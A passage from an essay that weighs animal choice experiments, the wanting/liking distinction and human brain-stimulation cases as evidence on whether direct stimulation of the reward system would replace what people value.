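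The researchers then let five other rats choose between the two rewards. They kept these rats at about 90% of their normal weight and implanted an electrode in each rat's medial forebrain bundle. Each session offered 100 free choices between half a second of current and either one or two sugar pellets. The current had five levels, set separately for each rat. The lowest was barely enough to make the rat press, and the highest produced 95% of its maximum pressing rate.

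The rats did not prefer the current to pellets at any level. They chose a single pellet significantly more often than the weakest current and the middle level, and two pellets more often than the two weakest levels. In the remaining comparisons they had no clear preference. Their preference for pellets tended to grow during the hour, so they were not eating their fill and then turning to the current. They got their daily food after the session, so their survival did not depend on choosing the pellets.

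McMurray and colleagues tested only five rats, and they suggest several reasons why their result differs from the starvation experiments. Electrodes nearer the middle of the brain may be more likely to make rats neglect food. Much of the older work offered ordinary rat chow, which is less tempting than sugar, and the severity and timing of food restriction may matter too. The strength of the current could be another reason. McMurray and colleagues used the lowest current that would keep each rat pressing steadily, while Shizgal and Conover's rats gave up sugar only when the stimulation was strong. Still, McMurray and colleagues' rats were hungry and had electrodes in a standard site, and a sugar pellet could compete with the current.

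### Cocaine against sweet water

Drugs are another form of direct stimulation, and researchers have tested them on many more animals than the few in the sugar-pellet experiment. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between two levers eight times a day. One lever sent a dose of cocaine into a vein. The other gave the rat 20 seconds to drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and each day they tried both levers twice before choosing. Of these rats, 94% preferred the sweet water.

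The rats still preferred the sweet water when the researchers increased the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that caused convulsions, and when they delayed the sweet water by up to 18 seconds. Eleven rats given access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days also preferred the sweet water, even though their daily cocaine intake more than tripled over that period. Rats in the same set-up preferred cocaine to plain water, so they were not choosing the sweet water just to drink.

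These rats' choices are a problem for a simple version of Kaufman's idea that direct stimulation should improve on ordinary pleasures. Lenoir and colleagues compared results from 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raised dopamine, a chemical messenger in the reward system, far more than sweet drinks did. The rats still preferred the sweet drink, so animals don't always choose the reward that raises dopamine more.

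These rats' choices don't support Nozick, though. Saccharin is itself a kind of shortcut, since it provides the sweetness of sugar without the calories. A rat that chooses it over cocaine may be choosing the reward it likes more.

Lenoir and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even when they were losing a lot of weight. The food was usually unsweetened, and in some studies it required ten times as many presses as the cocaine. But in one experiment all the monkeys preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet when both required the same number of presses. The difference from rats may be because primates are more susceptible to cocaine, or because a dry pellet is less attractive than a sweet drink.

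### What the price changes

Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by raising the number of lever presses needed to get the water. Cocaine always took two presses. The rats chose the two rewards equally often when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine. When it took 16 times as many, 10 of 11 rats had switched to cocaine.

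This is a problem for the replacement test. The rats presumably liked sweet water for the same reasons however much work it took to get, yet they chose it when it took less work and gave it up when it took more. Their switching shows how much they wanted sweet water compared with cocaine and the extra work, but not why they wanted it.

It can even be hard to tell whether an animal has given something up. Kearns describes an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues in which rats chose between heroin and saccharin. When each required one press, the rats chose heroin about 30% of the time. When saccharin required 32 presses and heroin still required one, they chose heroin about 70% of the time. Judged by their choices, they now preferred heroin. But more than 90% of their presses were for saccharin, so a larger share of their effort went to it than before.

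Effort can also overstate how much an animal prefers a reward. Cantin and colleagues offered rats one reward at a time and required more presses after each one until the rat gave up. The rats would make about twice as many presses for cocaine as for sweet water, but when the same rats could choose between the two, they preferred sweet water. Cocaine is a stimulant, and several doses close together make a rat press more vigorously. When the researchers imposed a ten-minute wait after every reward, rats worked no harder for cocaine than for sweet water. Similarly, the early rats that pressed for current until they were exhausted might have shown a weaker preference for it if they had been offered a choice of rewards.

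### Company

Company is a better test than saccharin of whether direct stimulation would replace what people value. Kearns reports that when Venniro and colleagues gave rats about 15 choices a session between heroin and time with another rat, the rats voluntarily gave up heroin. But in an experiment by Marchant and colleagues, rats chose alcohol over company about 80% of the time when each required one press. They didn't choose company as often as alcohol until alcohol required 24 presses.

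Other experiments have tested whether drugs and their alternatives are substitutes. Kearns brings together results for cocaine and heroin, including some for a break from the threat of electric shock:

| Alternative | Cocaine | Heroin |
|---|---|---|
| Another rat's company | Partial substitutes | Independent |
| Water sweetened with saccharin | Independent | Complements |
| A break from the threat of shock | Complements | Partial substitutes |

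Kearns suggests that cocaine and company can replace each other because both are arousing, and that heroin can replace a break from danger because both bring relief. If so, a rat that takes cocaine when company becomes harder to earn may be getting some of the same reward from another source, which is an assumption of the replacement test. But Smith and colleagues found that cocaine did not substitute for company when the other rat had also been taking cocaine, although that rat's company still substituted for cocaine.

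When a drug and an activity are complements, easier access to the drug increases the activity, which is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. A rat that wants heroin and saccharin together will not give up saccharin when heroin becomes easier to get. People might likewise use a stimulation device to enjoy concerts more, and a cheap device would then increase concert attendance.

### How often an animal gets to choose

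If heroin and company are independent, it is puzzling that Venniro's rats gave up heroin. Kearns thinks the small number of choices may explain it. With only 15 choices a session, a rat gives up a meeting with its partner each time it takes heroin. An animal with hundreds of choices can have plenty of both.

In a 1980 study by Elsmore and colleagues, baboons chose between food and heroin throughout the day. When they could choose every two minutes, they took about 80 of each. When choices were scarcer, with a 12-minute wait between them, the baboons took far less heroin but only a little less food, treating heroin as a luxury and food as a necessity. A person with a stimulation device would also have limited time each day, and might use the device less before eating less.

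What animals can get outside the experiment also affects their choices. Kim and colleagues found that rats chose cocaine more often if they could get saccharin after the session, presumably because they could then have saccharin without choosing it. Access to cocaine after the session did not make them choose cocaine less often, although by the same reasoning it should have. Kearns suggests that animals may take later supplies of food and drink into account more than later supplies of a drug. This could make them poor guides to what a person would do after thinking about the rest of the week.

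Some apparent refusals of drugs may be habits. Vandaele and colleagues gave rats unlimited water before and during the session, and the rats still chose water over cocaine, although they often did not drink the water. In another experiment, rats kept choosing saccharin after the researchers had paired it with a chemical that made them ill. If a rat presses a lever out of habit for something it no longer wants, its choice does not show a preference.

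Monkeys in a more varied task did respond to such changes. Brown, Effinger and colleagues (2021), in *Economic choice between remifentanil and food in squirrel monkeys*, trained ten monkeys to choose on a touchscreen between sweetened milk and a very short-acting opioid. The amounts changed from trial to trial, and the monkeys' choices depended on both. They chose one unit of the drug over one unit of milk more often than they chose two units of the drug over three of milk. When they drank their fill of milk before a session, they chose the drug more often, and did so on the first day. When the researchers replaced the drug with salt water, the monkeys chose that option less often. Their overall preference between the drug and milk stayed stable over many months of repeated opioid use.

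### The few rats that chose cocaine

Averages hide large differences between animals. Cantin and colleagues reviewed five years of their laboratory's experiments and found that 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine to water sweetened with saccharin. Even among the rats that had taken the most cocaine beforehand, fewer than 15% preferred it. The rats that preferred cocaine did not dislike saccharin, since they drank about as much of it as the others did when it was the only thing available.

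The researchers then kept three of the cocaine-preferring rats hungry and replaced the saccharin with sugar, which would have given them calories they needed. All three still preferred cocaine. Eight hungry rats from the majority became more willing to work for the sweet option. They had been willing to do about five and a half times as much work for saccharin as for cocaine, and they would do more than ten times as much for sugar as for cocaine.

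Cantin and colleagues think the minority may be vulnerable to addiction while most rats are resilient to it. Three hungry rats are too few to show whether that is right, but the split in the larger group is a problem for the argument from direct stimulation. Premise 2 is about people in general, and if people differ as much as these rats, it would be true of only a minority. The replacement test could then show something only about the people who gave up their activities, and the rest would provide no support for premise 4, which is about what everyone ultimately wants.

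## Does reward stimulation give pleasure or only the urge to repeat it?

A rat that presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation until it is exhausted wants the stimulation but may not enjoy it. In the 1980s most researchers would have assumed that it did, because the leading theory held that dopamine, which rises in response to food, sex, addictive drugs and rewarding brain stimulation, produced the pleasure of all of them. Roy Wise, who developed the theory, wrote that "all of life's pleasures" lose their ability to arouse an animal when a drug blocks dopamine, but he later withdrew the claim.

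Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, also believed the theory until their own experiments contradicted it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they divide reward into three processes. Wanting is the pull towards a reward, liking is the pleasure of having it, and learning links the reward to whatever predicts it. For example, the smell from a bakery draws a woman in, she enjoys a bun, and the next day the shop sign makes her hungry. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, describe a cycle in which wanting dominates before the reward and liking during it, while learning can happen at any point. Because the three usually occur together, people easily mistake them for a single process.

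Wanting in this sense differs from ordinary desire. A smoker who has sincerely decided to stop can still feel a pull when a friend takes out a packet of cigarettes. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, writes "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this pull, and argues that it can act on people without their noticing. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

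### Reading a rat's face

Either wanting or liking could explain an animal's choices, so to tell the two apart, researchers look at how it reacts to a taste. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren took a test that a colleague had devised for human babies and adapted it for rats. They ran a tube into the rat's mouth so they could deliver a taste whether or not the rat would have sought it out. In SSIB's series, Grill recalls that they wanted to explain why some treated rats never approached or sampled their food.

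A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, and one that tastes bitter quinine gapes and rubs its chin. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, give reasons to think that these reactions track pleasure and are not mere reflexes. Rats react more positively to the same sugar when they are hungry. A rat that felt sick after a sweet taste gapes at that taste the next time. Rats whose brainstem no longer connects with the upper brain still show these reactions, but hunger no longer changes how they react, and they can't learn to dislike a taste.

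A rat's facial reactions do not prove that it feels anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks animals may react without feeling, and that science cannot settle whether they feel. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another person's feelings either, so it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals. But he also believes that liking can be unconscious, even in people. The argument from direct stimulation is about felt pleasure, so studies that ask people how much they enjoy something are a useful check on the evidence from rats.

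### Too little dopamine and too much

Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in two of the main reward areas of rats' brains. Rats in this condition can walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless fed artificially. Yet they reacted to sugar and quinine just as normal rats do, which is evidence against the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, increased their liking as usual. The rats still liked sweet tastes even though they no longer wanted food.

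Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, but Robinson and Berridge's review reports that they give normal pleasantness ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. Suppressing dopamine in volunteers reduces how much they want drugs but not how much they like them.

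Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with only a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears dopamine away. As a result, the mice had 70% more dopamine between their nerve cells. On a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they set off sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they showed no more liking for it than ordinary mice did.

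One result seems to conflict with this. *Dopamine levels modulate the updating of tastant values*, by Costa, Gutierrez and colleagues, reports that mice that lacked this protein entirely developed a more positive bias towards sugar than their normal littermates. But the study measured this with a drinking bottle, and a mouse may drink more because the bottle attracts it more strongly, even if the sugar tastes no better.

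### The salt lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) asked whether an animal could want something that had never given it pleasure. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar, and a third with nothing. The twelve rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

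The researchers then gave the rats injections that made them crave salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever slid out, but no salt followed. The rats went to the lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever became no more attractive, and the rats still ignored the third lever.

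If rats learned the value of a cue only from past rewards, they would have had to taste the salt again before they wanted the lever. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the brain recalculates the pull of a cue each time the animal meets it. In simplified form:

pull = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*

Here *r* is the value the rat has learned, *κ* depends on the current state of its body and brain, and *γV* is the discounted value of what it expects later. When *κ* is 1, log *κ* is 0, so the pull depends only on what the rat has learned. If the learned terms add up to −2 and salt deficiency raises log *κ* to 5, the pull becomes +3, although the rat has learned nothing new. This *κ* must apply to salt in particular, because the sugar lever's pull did not change.

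The experiment separates wanting from past pleasure, but not from all pleasure. More than 80% of the rats made liking reactions to the lever before they had tasted any salt that day. When the salt arrived, they showed 40 times as many signs of liking as on any previous day. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) likewise say in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that salt deficiency increases both the wanting and the liking of salt. A hedonist could therefore say that the rats went to the lever because their brains had correctly predicted pleasure.

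### Electrodes that made rats eat

An experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein gives more direct evidence about electrodes. Rats will press levers to receive current in the lateral hypothalamus, and the current also makes them eat. To test whether the current made food taste better, Berridge and Valenstein switched it on and watched the rats' faces for signs of liking or disgust. Castro and colleagues report that the rats ate more than four times as much food but showed no more liking for sugar and, if anything, more disgust.

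This doesn't quite prove that the current gave no pleasure. The test measured whether it made sugar taste better, and a rat might enjoy the current itself while its food tasted the same. An electrode also excites many kinds of cell around its tip. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* (2021) identifies cells in the same region that respond to how good sugar tastes and can make it taste better. A device that targeted those cells more selectively might increase liking even though the electrode did not.

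### What dopamine does

Robinson and Berridge conclude in their review that most researchers in the field no longer think dopamine causes pleasure, though they quote prominent addiction scientists who still write as if it does. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) treats the distinction between liking and wanting as standard in research on overeating. Scientists still disagree about whether "wanting" is the right name for what dopamine contributes.

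*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) describes experiments by John Salamone which suggest that dopamine affects how hard an animal will work. When food is free, changes in dopamine don't alter which food the animal prefers. When the better food requires effort, more dopamine makes the animal work harder for it.

Others hold that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) presents evidence that this account is incomplete. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the lever and others go to where the food will arrive. Both groups learn that the lever predicts food, but the burst of dopamine shifts from the food to the lever only in the first group. Blocking dopamine keeps rats from learning to approach the lever, but not from learning to go to the food.

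On any of these accounts, dopamine could keep a rat pressing a lever without giving it pleasure, so the argument from direct stimulation does not depend on which account is correct.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), however, argues that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding something is, and that the cases where wanting and liking separate often involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in cocaine addiction. This suggests that people can usually trust their wants as a guide to what they will enjoy. But a stimulation device also interferes artificially, so wants are least reliable as a guide in the case the argument depends on.

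### What follows for the lever

If a rat presses the lever because it wants the stimulation without liking it, its pressing does not show that it was seeking pleasure. The device also fails to meet the condition in premise 1, because it has not provided the experiential benefit of eating or of anything else.

If a device produced only an urge to go on using it, the replacement test would also give the wrong answer, as it would for the bread buyer who took up swimming. If someone left research for such a device, we would learn nothing from that about why they had done research.

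Lever-pressing alone can't show whether any particular rat enjoyed the current, but patients with electrodes can at least describe what they feel.

### Muehlhauser's argument

Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, uses this research against the claim that pleasure is all people desire. He is also responding to people who would make a superintelligent machine safe by programming it to maximize pleasure. He starts by offering people a machine that would give them "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. Its makers would hook them up and launch them into deep space with the machine, so that nobody could ever interfere. He says most people decline because they also want to visit Costa Rica or help the people they love.

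Muehlhauser concludes that people "desire more than pleasure". He accepts that people can be wrong about their own desires, so he relies on evidence from neuroscience. He cites the Parkinson's patients, the mice with extra dopamine and an earlier salt experiment from Berridge's group. He also notes that when a drug raises people's dopamine, the size of the rise correlates with how much more of the drug they say they want, but not with how much they say they like it. He says people confuse wanting with liking because single neurons in the ventral pallidum, a small region deep in the brain, can carry signals for both, as well as for learning.

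The argument changes the meaning of "want". The wish to see Costa Rica is a desire in the ordinary sense, one a person can explain and make plans to fulfil. The brain studies mostly examine the urge for sugar, salt and drugs. They show that this urge can occur without pleasure, but not that the wish to see Costa Rica can.

### A device that stimulates liking too

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post raised a different objection, that people who refuse the machine may not really want travel and friends, but "also want a dopamine hit". If so, a proper device would stimulate wanting as well as liking, and perhaps learning too. On this view, the experiments show only that earlier devices were badly designed.

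Liking is hard to stimulate because the sites that increase it are tiny. Castro and colleagues describe one of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in the back half of a rat's ventral pallidum. Injecting an opioid drug there makes sugar more pleasant, but injecting it in the front half makes sugar less pleasant. Researchers have found similar "hotspots" in several other regions, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) reports a new one at the base of the forebrain. Each of three drugs injected there nearly doubled the rats' liking reactions to weak sugar water. One of the three, an opioid, cut those reactions to 61% of their usual number when injected a millimetre or two to the side.

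Even the hotspots may not be purely for pleasure. *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice* (2026) reports that a bitter taste also activates the hotspot in the ventral pallidum, and researchers have yet to identify which of its cells produce liking and which produce disgust. Anyone trying to produce pleasure by stimulating the hotspot would probably have to target specific types of cell as well as the right location.

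Murata and Berridge also found that their drugs produced no liking reactions until sugar reached the rat's mouth. This fits the theory that pleasure, like the loudness of a sound, can exist only as a quality of some other experience. A device that worked this way would make a meal more enjoyable but would do nothing for someone who wasn't eating, so its owner might cook more often. The evidence is limited, however, because Murata and Berridge tried only one dose of each drug, and the tongue and paw movements they measured might not reveal a general good mood.

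If engineers overcame these difficulties and built a device that produced liking alone, people might not give up much for it. Castro and colleagues describe salt-deprived rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. The rats showed signs of liking strong salt water when it was in their mouths, but they did not seek it out or drink it. An owner of the device might similarly enjoy every session but seldom switch it on, which would make premise 2 false.

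The commenter's combined device would avoid that problem, since the added wanting would bring people back to it. But if they then gave up their work and friends, nobody could tell whether the pleasure or the added wanting was responsible, and premise 3 depends on it being the pleasure. A fairer test, which nobody has run on people, would increase the liking and let the wanting adjust by itself.

### Is psychological hedonism refuted?

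The separation of wanting from liking refutes a crude form of hedonism, which holds that animals and people pursue things only because they expect pleasure. The most striking evidence comes from *Wanting what hurts* (2025), in which researchers used light to stimulate certain neurons in rats' amygdalas and the rats became attracted to the thing that hurt them.

Defenders of psychological hedonism can reply that not every urge is an ultimate desire. The cocaine users who thought both buttons gave them salt water didn't know they were choosing cocaine, so they weren't trying to get it. The forum post *Wanting and liking* gives the example of sexual drive, which people usually feel before they have had sex, and sometimes before they know what it is. Someone who doesn't know what sex is can't be pursuing its pleasures, but a hedonist can say that this person has an urge and does not yet have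 a desire with a definite aim.

Addiction is harder for the hedonist to explain. Some people plan for a drug, pay for it and take it although they no longer expect to enjoy it much. The hedonist can answer that they are trying to escape the misery of going without, since psychological hedonism covers avoiding pain as well as pursuing pleasure. In their review, Robinson and Berridge accept that this is true of many people, but point out that others relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, and without any distress. If so, some deliberate actions seem to aim at neither pleasure nor relief. The hedonist would have to say that in these cases an urge has overpowered what the person really wants, which is somewhat plausible when the person sincerely wishes to quit.

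Even if that answer fails, Muehlhauser's broader conclusion needs other support, because the fact that an addict can crave cocaine without enjoying it gives us no reason to think that a mother values her daughter's success for its own sake.

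## What have people done when they could produce the reward directly?

In 1950 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into patients' brains, hoping to treat schizophrenia and other severe illnesses. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, most of these patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, and the electrodes stayed in for a few days at first and later for years. Heath was particularly interested in the septal region, an area near the brain's midline that researchers had linked to pleasure, and he gave some patients a button to stimulate it themselves.

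In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep suddenly. For seventeen weeks the man had a small stimulator that counted how often he pressed to stimulate each of several points in his brain. He pressed most for a point in the septal region. Stimulating it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The current also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He may therefore have pressed to reach orgasm or to stay awake, and not only for the good feeling. Heath's own 1963 report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concludes that people will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure.

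### The patient known as B-19

Heath's most famous patient was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who had epilepsy and a history of drug use. He had also repeatedly been in hospital with suicidal depression (Moan and Heath, 1972, *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*). Heath let him stimulate several parts of his brain for limited periods, and B-19 soon concentrated on the septal region. In one three-hour session he pressed the button 1,200 times, about once every nine seconds. On two other occasions he pressed it 1,500 and 900 times. He protested each time the staff took the device away. He reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)" as well as sexual arousal.

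The sessions were part of an attempt to make B-19 heterosexual. He agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana, which makes it doubtful that he consented freely. Heath showed him a heterosexual pornographic film and later paid a 21-year-old prostitute $50 to have sex with him in a curtained room, while the researchers stimulated his septal region and recorded his brain waves from next door. Heath declared the experiment a success and said B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman. According to Scientific American, a later review casts doubt on Heath's claim that B-19 remained heterosexual.

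Some of Heath's other research was also abusive. proto.life (2018) reports that he tested LSD and bulbocapnine, a supposed brainwashing drug, on Black prisoners at Louisiana State Penitentiary without their knowledge. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* adds that he tested bulbocapnine for the CIA and denied for decades that he had given it to a prisoner. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that nearly everything written about the Tulane research praised it for almost twenty years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s. Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, argues in History News Network's *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim* that people now judge him by the standards of a later time. That may be fair to some of his implant work, but he presumably knew that others would object to the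 bulbocapnine experiment, since he denied it for decades.

The abuses also make Heath's evidence less reliable. B-19 was in custody and depended on a psychiatrist who plainly hoped to hear that the current felt good. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data".

Even if Heath's account is accurate, B-19's pressing is weak evidence for the same reason as the pressing of a rat alone in a box. He had the button for a few hours at a time in a hospital, where there was probably little else to do. Heath claimed that stimulation made B-19 more interested in the women who worked on the ward. If so, it increased his interest in sex rather than replacing it, but Heath had set out to produce this result.

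### Did the electrodes give pleasure?

In Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge doubt that people such as Heath's patients stimulated their brains because they liked the feeling. They think most so-called pleasure electrodes increased wanting without increasing liking. They suggest that very strong wanting may make everything around a person seem more attractive, and that the person may sincerely mistake this for pleasure. Even James Olds, who had spoken of "pleasure centers" in the 1950s, wrote in his last publication that it was still an open question whether rewards have anything like pleasure in common.

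Several details of the Tulane cases fit this reading. The narcoleptic man's impatience sounds more like wanting than enjoyment, and sexual arousal is partly an appetite for something that hasn't happened yet. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013) note in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* that Heath reported some sexual arousal in 54 patients after septal stimulation, but that the stimulation never produced an orgasm. People also readily say they are enjoying themselves. Gizmodo, summarising Berridge's view of B-19, points out that if you offer twenty people a brownie, half will say they love it before the second bite.

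However, B-19 reported more than arousal and a wish to continue. Moan and Heath write that he described, and they observed, states including relaxation, confidence and euphoria. Relaxation is hard to interpret as craving. Later patients of other doctors provide better evidence, since these reports come from Heath's own team.

One of them was a 49-year-old woman whose epileptic seizures sometimes began with an orgasmic feeling. Her doctors in Montreal, including Surbeck, had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures started. When they stimulated her left hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, she felt what they called orgasmic ecstasy. A second stimulation at the same strength produced the identical sensation, and so did a weaker current on the right. People usually regard this pleasure as the end of wanting, so it is difficult to explain as a mere urge for more. But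 each five-second stimulation set off abnormal electrical activity that outlasted it, including a 45-second seizure discharge on the right side. Her seizures had also produced the feeling without stimulation, and the same current might not produce it in someone else.

In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, Lai, Langevin and colleagues (2020) tested two combat veterans with severe post-traumatic stress disorder who had electrodes on both sides of the brain, mainly in the amygdala. The researchers stimulated one contact at a time, raising the voltage from 0 to 5 volts in one-volt steps, and the men mostly did not know the settings. Two specialists separately watched the recordings and classified what the men said, and the researchers kept only the results on which both agreed. These precautions make the reports more trustworthy than Heath's.

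Both men felt euphoria, one at 3 volts and the other at 2. The first laughed and said he "could do this all day". The second felt happier than he had since the tests began, described himself as "practically normal", and at another setting wanted to feel that way all the time. Both men seem to have liked the stimulation as well as wanted it, since they said that the experience was good and that they would like it to continue.

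At the higher voltages, 4 and 5 volts, the effects were mostly unpleasant, and at 5 volts the second man became angry and slammed his fists into the bed. Kaufman supposed that careful use of current could make pleasure purer and more intense. The current gave these men intense pleasure, but only at certain points in the brain and within a narrow range of voltages.

The first man's euphoria came with vivid scenes. He seemed to float outside his elementary school and over the driveway of a house where he had once lived, with its big oak tree, and he saw places he had never been to. He knew throughout that he was lying in a hospital bed, and he could picture the room and the doctor when asked. His device was somewhere between a stimulation device and an experience machine, because it gave him experiences to enjoy but did not make him believe they were real. He enjoyed them anyway, which supports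 Skidelsky's view that people can take pleasure in something without believing it. But when he saw a green pasture, he said again and again that he wished he were there, so he seems to have wanted the real place even while enjoying the illusion.

All of this is consistent with Kringelbach and Berridge's claim, which is about most electrodes, especially those in the regions that rats and Heath's patients stimulated. The later cases show that electrical stimulation can give people real pleasure, so Premise 1 is true of at least some pleasures, including euphoria that isn't about anything in particular.

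### A woman who could not stop

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest human case of someone neglecting her life for direct stimulation. A 48-year-old woman had been in chronic pain for more than ten years. Her doctors implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, in an area that relays sensations from the body, and gave her a control to turn on the current when the pain was bad. Soon afterwards she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations.

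Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* quotes the doctors' description. She found the sensations strongest when she kept the current at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. She became very aroused but did not reach orgasm. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She continued despite several episodes of a racing heartbeat. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

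In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, Lone Frank adds that the woman lost interest in her husband and children, and that her family finally pressed her to get help. Her behaviour is close to what premise 2 predicts. Unlike almost all other patients, she had a stimulator at home that she could use whenever she liked.

Her case is still weak support for premise 3. She had been an alcoholic and had sometimes taken more opioid painkillers than her doctors prescribed, so she was probably more vulnerable to addiction than most people, like the minority of rats that preferred cocaine to sweet water. The doctors had fitted the device to relieve her pain, so she may have used it partly for that. Berridge thinks her case looks more like compulsion than enjoyment. Gizmodo reports that she said the stimulation made her feel good but also guilty and anxious.

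She might also have become less active for physical reasons. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her verbal abilities got worse. Those effects would have made it harder for her to look after her family even if she still wanted to. In the last two years that the doctors describe, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing.

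Her requests for someone to limit her access count against the simplest form of the argument. If she had cared about her family only for the pleasure they gave her, she would have had little reason to ask anyone to take away a better source of pleasure. A psychological hedonist could answer that she was trying to avoid the anxiety and racing heartbeat, which were unpleasant in themselves. Her demands to have the stimulation back don't settle the matter, because we would first have to decide how much weight to give an addicted person's preferences.

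### A man who asked to be a little happier

Another patient asked for more and did not get it. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a 33-year-old German man who had suffered for many years from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, and this had helped with his symptoms. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and his anxiety out of 10. Nautilus gives these ratings:

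| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 | |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | |
| 4 volts | 10 | none | "like being high on drugs" |
| 5 volts | ecstatic | 7 | "fantastic but a bit too much" |

They agreed on 3 volts, where he felt roughly normal and the battery would last reasonably well. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage. He felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" over the following weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that it might not be healthy to live in permanent rapture and that he should leave room for his mood to respond to events. The man gave in. He came back for a few check-ups and then stopped, and nobody knows what happened to him after that.

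Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the patient and that it was expensive. They also argued that a patient's request doesn't oblige doctors to go beyond the usual therapeutic settings, since patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood.

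This man knew what a 10 felt like, and he still wanted more current a day later. But he was going home and wanted to be in a better mood there, so he wasn't choosing direct stimulation over the rest of his life. He had also turned down the most intense setting, because his anxiety returned at 5 volts. If Synofzik had agreed to his request, the man might have neglected everything else or enjoyed it more.

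His choice could also have been different at another setting. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, write that deep brain stimulation can affect both whether patients are able to make medical decisions and which treatment they choose. Meier and D'Sa propose switching the stimulation off to find out which preferences are more authentically the patient's own. The thirsty rats' choices also depended on stimulation, since they chose current just after a free burst and water otherwise. Nobody seems to have asked the German man what he wanted while the stimulator was off.

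### What other patients did

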